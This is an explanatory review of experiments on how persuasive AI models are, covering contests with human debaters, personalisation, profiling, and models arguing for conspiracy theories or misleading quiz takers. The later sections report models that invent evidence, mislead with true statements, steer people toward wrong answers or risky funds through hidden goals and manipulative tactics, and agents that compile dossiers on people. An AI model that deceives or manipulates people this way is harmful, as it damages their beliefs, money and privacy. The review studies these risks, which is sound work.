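After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for a second experiment with about eight hours of coaching. A tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far they had persuaded the other person in each of their conversations. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

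The coached debaters learned to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Their effect of 9.7 points was the largest of any human group, but the AI's effect in that experiment was 4.1 points larger.

In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to roughly the speed and reply length of a human debater. In the first experiment, a debater had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. The restricted models had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 51 words.

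The waiting was easy to enforce, but models are bad at hitting a word count. The researchers therefore changed the requested length every day, using this formula:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length in words, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. Suppose E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

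With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. So the models needed to write faster and at greater length to win. But even at human pace they tied with champion debaters who had prepared for weeks, and someone using a chatbot to persuade people would have no reason to impose these limits.

The AI's advantage may be smaller outside typed chat. Typing held the humans to about 34 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. The platform also blocked copying and pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't use prepared answers as a real campaigner might. In a phone call or on a doorstep, the gap in how much each side could say would be smaller, and humans might gain from tone of voice or from already knowing the person. GPT-4o's poor result in OpenAI's voice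 test fits this idea, although that model is old and nobody has repeated the expert contest in speech.

### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it delivered more information. The speed limit cut its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Under the limit, the people it was trying to persuade also rated it about 12 points lower both for strength of argument and for how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop in their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

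To test the explanation, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

final opinion = a + b × first opinion + c × log(claims) + d × human + other terms

The variable "human" is 1 for a human persuader and 0 for an AI. If AI has an advantage beyond the number of claims, the variable's coefficient, d, should be clearly below zero. It was −0.9 pp without the speed-limited models and +1.4 pp with them, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Across all human and model groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

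This correlation is stronger than the one in the 2025 experiments, but it leaves the same doubt about cause, because the speed limit changed message length and waiting time as well as the claims.

One comparison also fits the explanation badly. If about 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation. The speed-limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. When the limit cut the AI from 37 claims to 12, it lost 4.2 pp. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, the debaters, with 4.6 claims, should have scored another 3.6 pp lower. This rough calculation suggests that the debaters persuaded more per claim than the AI did.

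A separate American study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found no link between heavier use of named sources and numbers and larger changes of opinion. The study used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 persuasive conversations for ten tactics that might explain why some worked better. The tactic most strongly linked to persuasion was suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition. This may be partly because a chatbot has more reason to suggest a petition to someone who is already coming round.

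### Giving money, and what lasted

People can agree with a chatbot without giving anything up, so the fourth British experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the model to explain what donations achieve in practice.

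People who talked to the model gave 17.2 pence more than a control group that had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The model's lead of 10.8 pence is clear, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The claim in the paper's abstract that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain. The two increases give a ratio of 2.7, and because the interval for the canvassers starts at zero, the true ratio could be far higher or quite a bit lower.

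The canvassers were also working outside their usual medium, using typed chat to ask people to donate money they had just received. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to a small real decision, but a chatbot might not beat a canvasser at getting a stranger to sign up for a monthly donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees again in September 2026 and added the results to a revised version of the paper. Ten months had typically passed since the first two experiments and about five since the others. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. Persuadees from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

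In the 2025 experiments, conversations with GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of their effect after one month. The two results are compatible if the effect keeps fading. A single conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter more than its effect a year later suggests. Nobody in these experiments had repeated conversations about the same issue over months, as someone who uses a chatbot every day might.

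### One generation against the next

The expert study includes two pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one developer: ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, but their main tests treat the six models as one group, and ranking first doesn't establish a statistically clear lead over an older model. The AI's overall effect did not differ meaningfully among the three opinion experiments, although the models tested changed, which is weak evidence against a steep rise in persuasiveness during those months.

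Chen and colleagues compared models more directly, testing four on Americans in August 2025 and four in November, with Grok 4 in both rounds. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side and compared it with the share in a group that had no persuasive conversation.

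Grok 4's persuasive effect fell between August and November, from 12.7 to 10.7 points on the minimum wage and from 18.8 to 12.0 on immigration. Unless xAI changed the model without announcing it, the drops must come from chance or from the change in study design. In August the chatbots argued for the same side with everyone, while in November they argued against whatever each person already believed.

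Grok 4 was in both rounds, so it can serve as a common reference point. The table shows how much more persuasive than Grok 4 the other models were on the minimum wage.

| Developer | August model | Lead over Grok 4 (points) | November model | Lead over Grok 4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.4 | Gemini 3 | +2.9 |
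| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | +3.8 |

All three developers' newer models improved relative to Grok 4, by 2.8, 1.5 and 4.8 points, and all three improved on immigration too. But the published errors for individual models imply a standard error of up to 2.6 points for each gain, so none is firmly established, though OpenAI's comes closest. The change of design could also have widened the gaps between models. Google's two models also differ in more than age, since its Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its main ones.

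The ranking also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British experiments, and the other half a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points with the plain prompt, the largest of the four November models, and 11.0 with the information prompt, the smallest. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt, while Claude and Grok did slightly better. The expert study used an information prompt throughout its opinion experiments, so it may have understated how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be if newer OpenAI models also do worse with such prompts.

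Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that chatbots now beat campaign advertisements, by 20.3 points to 13.5 on immigration, whereas an earlier experiment with an older Claude model found no significant difference. The advertisements were videos of 30 to 60 seconds and the conversations were much longer, so the result compares a chatbot with a normal campaign tool but provides little evidence about skill. The evidence of improvement also comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in more than the models used.

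The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, makes a stronger claim about capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models tried to change people's minds on nine controversial topics. It reports a "strong positive correlation" between a model's general capability and its success. The experiment is relevant because the participants were human, but the 2026 summary omits the correlation coefficient and the numbers of models and participants. The result is therefore weak evidence, since a correlation across five models would mean much less than one across fifty.

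The laboratory tested ten newer models only on other language models, and in those tests the pattern did not hold. GPT-5.2 was the least successful at changing a simulated voter's choice, at 65%, compared with 92% for a far smaller open model from ByteDance. The report nonetheless concludes that current reasoning models persuade much better than earlier generations, though its evidence for the newer models comes only from these simulations.

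### Why the results don't form a trend line

Putting all these effects on one chart by date would be misleading. In the 2025 experiments, the newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 15.4 pp with the information prompt. In the 2026 contest, a group of mostly newer models moved it by 12.9 pp with the same kind of prompt. A line through the two points would slope downward, but AI almost certainly didn't become less persuasive.

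These are two of the most similar studies available. Both took place in the UK and used text conversations of similar length and the same 0 to 100 scale. But in the 2026 study, the control group also chatted with an AI, and the ten policy statements each included a drawback, for example that keeping the monarchy costs taxpayers money. Either difference could change the result by a few points, which is as much as anyone would expect a new generation of models to add. Most other pairs of studies differ more. The 20.3 points on immigration in the American study are a change in the share of people who support a policy, so they can't be compared with points on the 0 to 100 scale.

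A meta-analysis divides every effect by its standard deviation, which puts the effects in the same units but doesn't remove the other differences between studies. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate how persuasion changed with compute because people in the same experiment talked to models of different sizes. Estimating a trend over time would similarly require including at least one old model in every new experiment, as Grok 4 was included in both American rounds.

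A good part of the apparent rise from parity with humans in 2024 to a clear lead in 2026 may also come from a change in format. The early contests mostly used written messages, which people could take as long as they needed to write, while the later ones used live chat, which favours fast writing. When Hackenburg and colleagues took away the AI's advantages in speed and length, 2025 and 2026 models only matched humans. Better models probably still account for some of the rise, since their human opponents had also become much stronger.

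## Does tailoring messages to the individual make models more persuasive?

A model might also become more persuasive by adapting its messages to what it learns about the person it is talking to. This is called personalisation, though political campaigners usually call it microtargeting. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to aim advertisements at American voters in 2016. Campaigns then needed people to write each version of a message, whereas a language model can write a new one for every voter at almost no cost.

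To tailor a message, a model has to learn something about a person and use it to choose what to say. It can do both well and still be no more persuasive, because the tailored message may not have a larger effect than the best untailored one.

### What a tailored message has to beat

Suppose a campaign wants support for a new bus route, and half the voters are commuters and half are retired. It has one message about faster journeys and another about staying independent in old age. They would raise support by these amounts, in percentage points:

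| | Faster journeys | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 8 | 5 |
| Retired people | 6 | 7 |

If everyone gets the message about faster journeys, the average effect is 7 points. If each group gets the message that works best on it, the average is 7.5, so tailoring adds half a point. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones would give 7.5 against 5.5, a gain of two points. The relevant figure is the half point, because no sensible campaign would send every group a mismatched message.

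The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to. If it guesses correctly 70% of the time and always acts on the guess, the average effect is 6.9 points, slightly less than if it sent everyone the same message. Even perfect knowledge would add only half a point here, because the two groups respond fairly similarly.

Real voters may well respond to the same message in similar ways. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite earlier research in which political messages moved people with different demographic traits by broadly similar amounts. They also cite a study in which microtargeting had a real advantage, but only on some issues. A language model can write many different messages, so it might find an argument that works unusually well on one person, but the gain from doing so still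 depends on how differently people respond.

### Adverts for extraverts

The best-known evidence that tailoring makes language models' messages more persuasive comes from seven small experiments, with 1,788 participants in total, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants marked on an 11-point scale which advert in each pair was more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

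More extraverted people had a stronger preference for the advert written for extraverts, by 0.40 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extraversion. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, while agreeableness had no detectable effect. When Matz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 people, the three figures fell to 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20. Telling some of these people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities didn't detectably weaken these associations.

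So a model that is now very old could tailor an advert to a personality type from a one-line prompt. We can't tell whether its advert would have beaten a good untailored one, because participants chose between an advert for one type of person and an advert for the opposite type. As in the bus example, that comparison can make tailoring look much more useful than it is. Participants here only judged the adverts, although *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, notes that the series also measured willingness to pay or donate.

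Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political adverts matched to their personality as more persuasive than generic ones. But people's ratings can change without their behaviour changing. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

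### Debating someone who knows your age

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold a live debate with either GPT-4 or another human. Some of the opponents received basic demographic information about the participant. GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had this information. People who debated GPT-4 with the information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without it.

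Summaries of the study often quote a second figure, 64.4%, which is the odds of 1.812 to 1 converted to a probability (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). It is the chance that GPT-4 would do better than the human, excluding ties, not the share of people who changed their minds.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls the 64.4% a "success rate" and cites the study as confirming how much personalisation adds. But the 81.2% combines the effects of replacing the human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the information. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it.

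According to Noels and colleagues, GPT-4 without the information was about as persuasive as a human. This suggests that the information helped, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A clear lead over humans with the information and an unclear lead without it don't establish a clear difference between the two conditions, especially with 900 participants split across all the conditions.

### GPT-4 against its own generic messages

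Hackenburg and Margetts tested the right comparison on 8,587 Americans, using messages of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote in July 2023. Each person gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party, and a computer then assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- A control group read no message.
- The "best message" group read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader.
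- The accurately targeted group read a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes.
- The falsely targeted group read a message based on attributes that weren't theirs.

GPT-4 had instructions not to mention the attributes, so that readers wouldn't notice the tailoring. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people's views, compared with the control group.

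| Issue | Untailored | Accurately targeted | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than the untailored ones, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Each extra attribute given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and no single attribute worked better than the others.

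Tailoring a message to the wrong person did seem to make it less persuasive. The untailored messages were about twice as persuasive as the falsely targeted ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar result from two experiments on charity appeals. Falsely personalised appeals did consistently worse than the others, while correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two experiments. Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones therefore overstates the benefit of tailoring.

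Accurate targeting may have failed because the best argument for NATO is the best argument for almost everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may not know what particular groups of Americans believe, or may reduce them to stereotypes, so that its attempts to appeal to them fail. Readers barely noticed that the messages were meant to fit them, as those who got an accurately targeted message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who got an untailored one to say it would appeal most to someone somewhat like them.

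Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that the model had not tailored its messages enough, and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point and said they had never claimed that personalisation cannot work. They rejected the second because attributes like party and race strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns have this information about voters but rarely have their personality scores.

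The reply seems right for a campaign working from a voter file, but the objection matters more for forecasts, because a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year could know far more about them than their age and party.

### Personalisation in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models somewhat richer information in the political conversations of 2024 and 2025. They tried three methods:

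- **Prompting.** The model's instructions included the persuadee's first rating of the issue and a written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on conversations, about half of which came with the persuadee's rating, explanation and nine further facts, such as education, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to them.
- **Reward model.** The researchers trained the reward model on the same kinds of information. In a random half of the new conversations, it also had the persuadee's details when it chose between candidate replies.

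Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The effect was similar across methods and studies, and never exceeded one percentage point. It is probably real, but prompting the model to argue with facts and evidence added five times as much.

This estimate of 0.43 points is the best evidence on how much having information in advance adds to what a model learns during the conversation. It doesn't measure the full effect of tailoring, because the "unpersonalised" conversations also contained some. Once a persuadee has explained why he distrusts the railways, any competent model will respond to his reasons.

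Adapting to the listener could have a larger total effect than that. It may partly explain why conversations persuaded people more than written messages, but conversations also contain more text and more arguments, and nobody has separated these causes. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes another case in which the result depended on the comparison. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots adapted their answers to people's political preferences, and personalisation ranked as the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis. They then ran a fourth experiment with a control group that received unpersonalised answers. *Personalized to Persuade* classes personalisation as ineffective in that experiment, as it does in the large British study.

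### Why the experiments disagree

Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the conflict between findings to differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. The studies also measured different outcomes and used different comparisons.

| Study | Participants | What the model knew | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone adverts | 120 and 471 | One personality trait | Advert for the opposite trait | Rated effectiveness |
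| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Basic demographics | Human without the information | Agreement after a debate |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine demographic and political facts | Same model without the information | Agreement after a message |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, often with nine other facts | Same model or method without the information | Agreement after a conversation |

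The estimated benefit of tailoring shrinks as the comparison gets stricter. A loose comparison can make almost any improvement look like an effect of personalisation. Noels and colleagues describe a study by El Baff and colleagues in which language models rewrote "ineffective" political arguments to suit liberals or conservatives. People rated the new versions as more effective, but a competent rewrite for a general reader might have achieved the same.

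Sample size matters too. Suppose opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's first ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two equal groups, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / d)²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.43 points takes about 19,000 people in each group. An experiment with 450 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of 2.8 points or more. If the true benefit of tailoring is under a point, most experiments of that size will miss it, and the few that detect it will overestimate it.

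Knowing someone's demographics or stated views probably adds between zero and one point to a model's effect on their political opinions. Personal details could matter more in advertising, because a choice between phones, for example, depends more on taste, and there may be no single argument that works on nearly everyone. They may also matter more in phishing emails, which have to look as if they were meant for the recipient.

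### Finding things out about people

Learning about a person used to be the expensive part of tailoring a message, but it has become much cheaper. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that writes a dossier on someone from sources that anyone can search online. On intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, the agent matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers rated their own dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate was that a dossier would take a person 30 hours to produce.

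The agent worked out one man's address from his email domain, which contained his house number and an abbreviation of his street name. It occasionally found evidence of affairs and hidden relatives. Some of its methods went well beyond ordinary searching, such as inferring a person's time zone from when they saved changes to computer code. This work takes many steps and some programming, so models have probably improved at it a lot as they have become better agents.

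Smartphone data is another source of personal information. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to make inferences about a phone's owner. The inferences were sometimes wrong, but often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's. About 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. One was that the user or someone close to them had experienced trauma and was looking for information about it. The participant rated this inference as accurate, and it would be more useful to a manipulator than a party affiliation.

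A chatbot can also ask users for personal details. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, studied chatbots built to draw such details out of their users.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the ability to infer personal information through a game in which a detective questions a target, who may be lying, and tries to guess a hidden personal fact. The study covers 5,060 conversations and includes humans and 35 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists inference among the abilities its research has demonstrated.

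The game is well suited to measuring a trend because old and new models face the same task. If the conversations were split equally among the 35 models and the human group, each would have about 140. A single model's success rate would then be known only to within about eight percentage points, but the trend across all 35 could be estimated much more precisely. However, the game ends with the guess, so it doesn't show whether models that guess better are also more persuasive.

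More reasoning doesn't always make a model's guesses about users more accurate. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot, examined what models produced about users from their ongoing chats and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between a fast model and GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons in several steps before answering. This is weak evidence about capability, partly because the study measured accuracy as users perceived it. The models also tended to withhold details that could identify someone, so their answers may understate what they could infer.

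### Does the benefit grow with capability?

No published study appears to have measured whether newer models gain more from personalisation than older ones. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest. They estimated the benefit separately for each of their studies and for open and commercial models, and found similar benefits in each case. This is some evidence against rapid growth, but they didn't design the comparison to test differences between model generations, and all their models date from May 2025 or earlier.

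A direct test would give an old model and a new one the same information about half of their persuadees and compare the gains:

growth = (new model with information − new model without) − (old model with information − old model without)

Detecting a small change would require a very large study. Under the same assumptions as before, finding out whether the benefit had doubled from 0.43 to 0.86 points would take about 150,000 people, twice the number in the largest study so far. Detecting a jump from 0.43 to 3 points, which is closer to what people fear, would take only about 4,300.

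Such a test should also give the model the kind of information assistants now have. *Tailored to you* notes that assistants can draw on memory of past conversations, instructions that users write about themselves and data from other apps, and it compares personalisation from memory with personalisation from a survey. It also describes a long-running trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied whether a chatbot could see earlier chats, but the trial measured wellbeing and how much people liked the chatbot. No study appears to have tested whether a model persuades someone better after reading months of their conversations, or after inferring what they are afraid of.

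## Can models lead people to false beliefs and harmful choices?

Most experiments so far concerned policy questions that have no right answer, such as whether to keep the monarchy. A model that changes someone's mind about such questions may not harm them. To find out whether models can mislead people, researchers need to use false claims, questions with known answers, or choices that could leave a person worse off.

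In the best-known early study, published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. GPT-4 argued only against the theories, so the study couldn't show whether true claims are more persuasive, perhaps because people can tell they have better evidence. A model might be able to talk people into conspiracy theories just as easily.

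### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models could argue people into or out of believing conspiracy theories, in four experiments on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. An automated fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false. Each person was then randomly assigned to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. People typically sent the model four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

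The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing requests, with a prompt that allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

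None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The first experiment still randomly assigned people to its two groups, so the gap of about 26 points between them clearly shows that the model changed beliefs. It is less certain how much of the gap came from raising belief and how much from lowering it. Costello and colleagues assume that belief would have stayed the same without the persuasion, as it did among control groups in similar earlier experiments. If it would instead have fallen by 3 points, the model raised belief by 16.6 points and lowered it by only 9.1, which means it was better at promoting false beliefs than at reducing them.

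Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

People also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. This pattern may not hold for newer models. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and left out conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, people rated the models that argued against the theories slightly higher.

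### Telling the model to stick to the truth

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to persuade using only accurate arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect when arguing against the theories hardly changed, at 11.0 points. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

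Part of the drop came from a change in the model's behaviour. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points among those people. If x is the effect in the remaining 85.2% of conversations, then:

4.55 = 0.852 × x − 0.148 × 14.4

This gives x = 7.8. So failures to comply explain about 3.3 points of the 7.4-point drop, and weaker persuasion explains the other 4. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failures to comply, but by this calculation those failures account for slightly less than half of the drop. The split is rough, because the model probably failed to comply most often on the least believable theories.

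The 7.8 points are worrying in their own right because the model was mostly telling the truth. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model arguing that aircraft trails are a mind-control programme could truthfully mention that governments have run secret drug experiments on their own citizens. A fact-checker who checked each claim in the conversation would find few that were false.

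### Correcting the false beliefs

After the models had promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have lied, and had a new instance of GPT-4o rebut the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending lower than it was before the models promoted it.

These were very favourable conditions for a correction. Participants received it within minutes, with a written warning, from a model that had the full transcript and the persuader's instructions. Someone who gets the same falsehoods from a propaganda chatbot would rarely have any of these advantages. Because the researchers corrected all participants before they left, the experiments couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

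### Four newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four of the best models available at the time. They had their developers' usual safeguards, and the prompt again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
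|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

When prompted to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%, so people came away believing the theory less. The other three models complied almost every time. When instructed to argue against the theories, these three lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Gemini changed beliefs more when it argued against a theory than when it promoted one (25.3 points versus 16.1), while Claude and Grok changed them somewhat more when they promoted one.

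Of the three models that complied, Claude had the lowest proportion of false claims and the largest effect, while Gemini had the highest proportion and the smallest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the earlier evidence that inaccurate claims don't persuade people better than accurate ones.

Participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. When models promoted a theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by at most 8.8 points, a rise that could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about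 what they privately believe. However, nobody published anything, and all the participants started out undecided. Committed believers, who presumably do most of the posting, might behave differently.

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

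### Right and wrong answers

Quiz questions make it easy to agree on what counts as misleading someone. Liu and colleagues (often cited as Schoenegger et al.) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for steering them to an assigned answer. For each question, a computer randomly chose whether the assigned answer was right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and they knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

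A second experiment tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Steered to the right answer | Steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Relative to the room for each effect, people were harder to mislead than to help. Claude eliminated about 41% of the errors they would otherwise have made when it was honest, and spoiled about 22% of the answers they would otherwise have got right when it was deceptive. Its deception had the larger effect in absolute terms, at 15.1 percentage points against 12.2, but people on their own got only 29.8% of the questions wrong, so there was much less room to help them than to mislead them.

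This doesn't contradict the conspiracy experiments, which included only people who were already undecided. Many quiz takers knew the answer or could make a good guess, and that protected them. Models can probably mislead people most easily on questions where they have no idea of the answer, which are also the ones people most want advice on.

Claude's lead over the paid humans was larger when it was deceiving people. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with humans, and rates that high left little room for a difference.

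The DeepSeek experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the types of question that appeared in both. DeepSeek misled people more often than the human persuaders did (34.7% against 28.2%), but it was not reliably better at steering people to the truth.

It's hard to say which of the two models was the better deceiver. Claude had the larger lead over humans, but DeepSeek reduced people's accuracy more (17.5 points against 15.1). The second experiment replaced the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories, which could explain either difference.

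People also learned to distrust the models. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had seen through one of Claude's deceptions, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human's deception made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that a model that repeatedly misleads the same person may lose credibility, at least when that person finds out.

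### Policies, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured choices as well as beliefs in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, people discussed an issue such as facial recognition and could then donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

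About a third of the participants read cards that made a one-sided case. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive them. Akbulut and colleagues call this non-explicit steering. The rest talked to Gemini under explicit steering, in which it also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

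The table gives the percentage of people who did each thing. The rows on switching sides include only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: switched funds | 35 | 62 | 65 |
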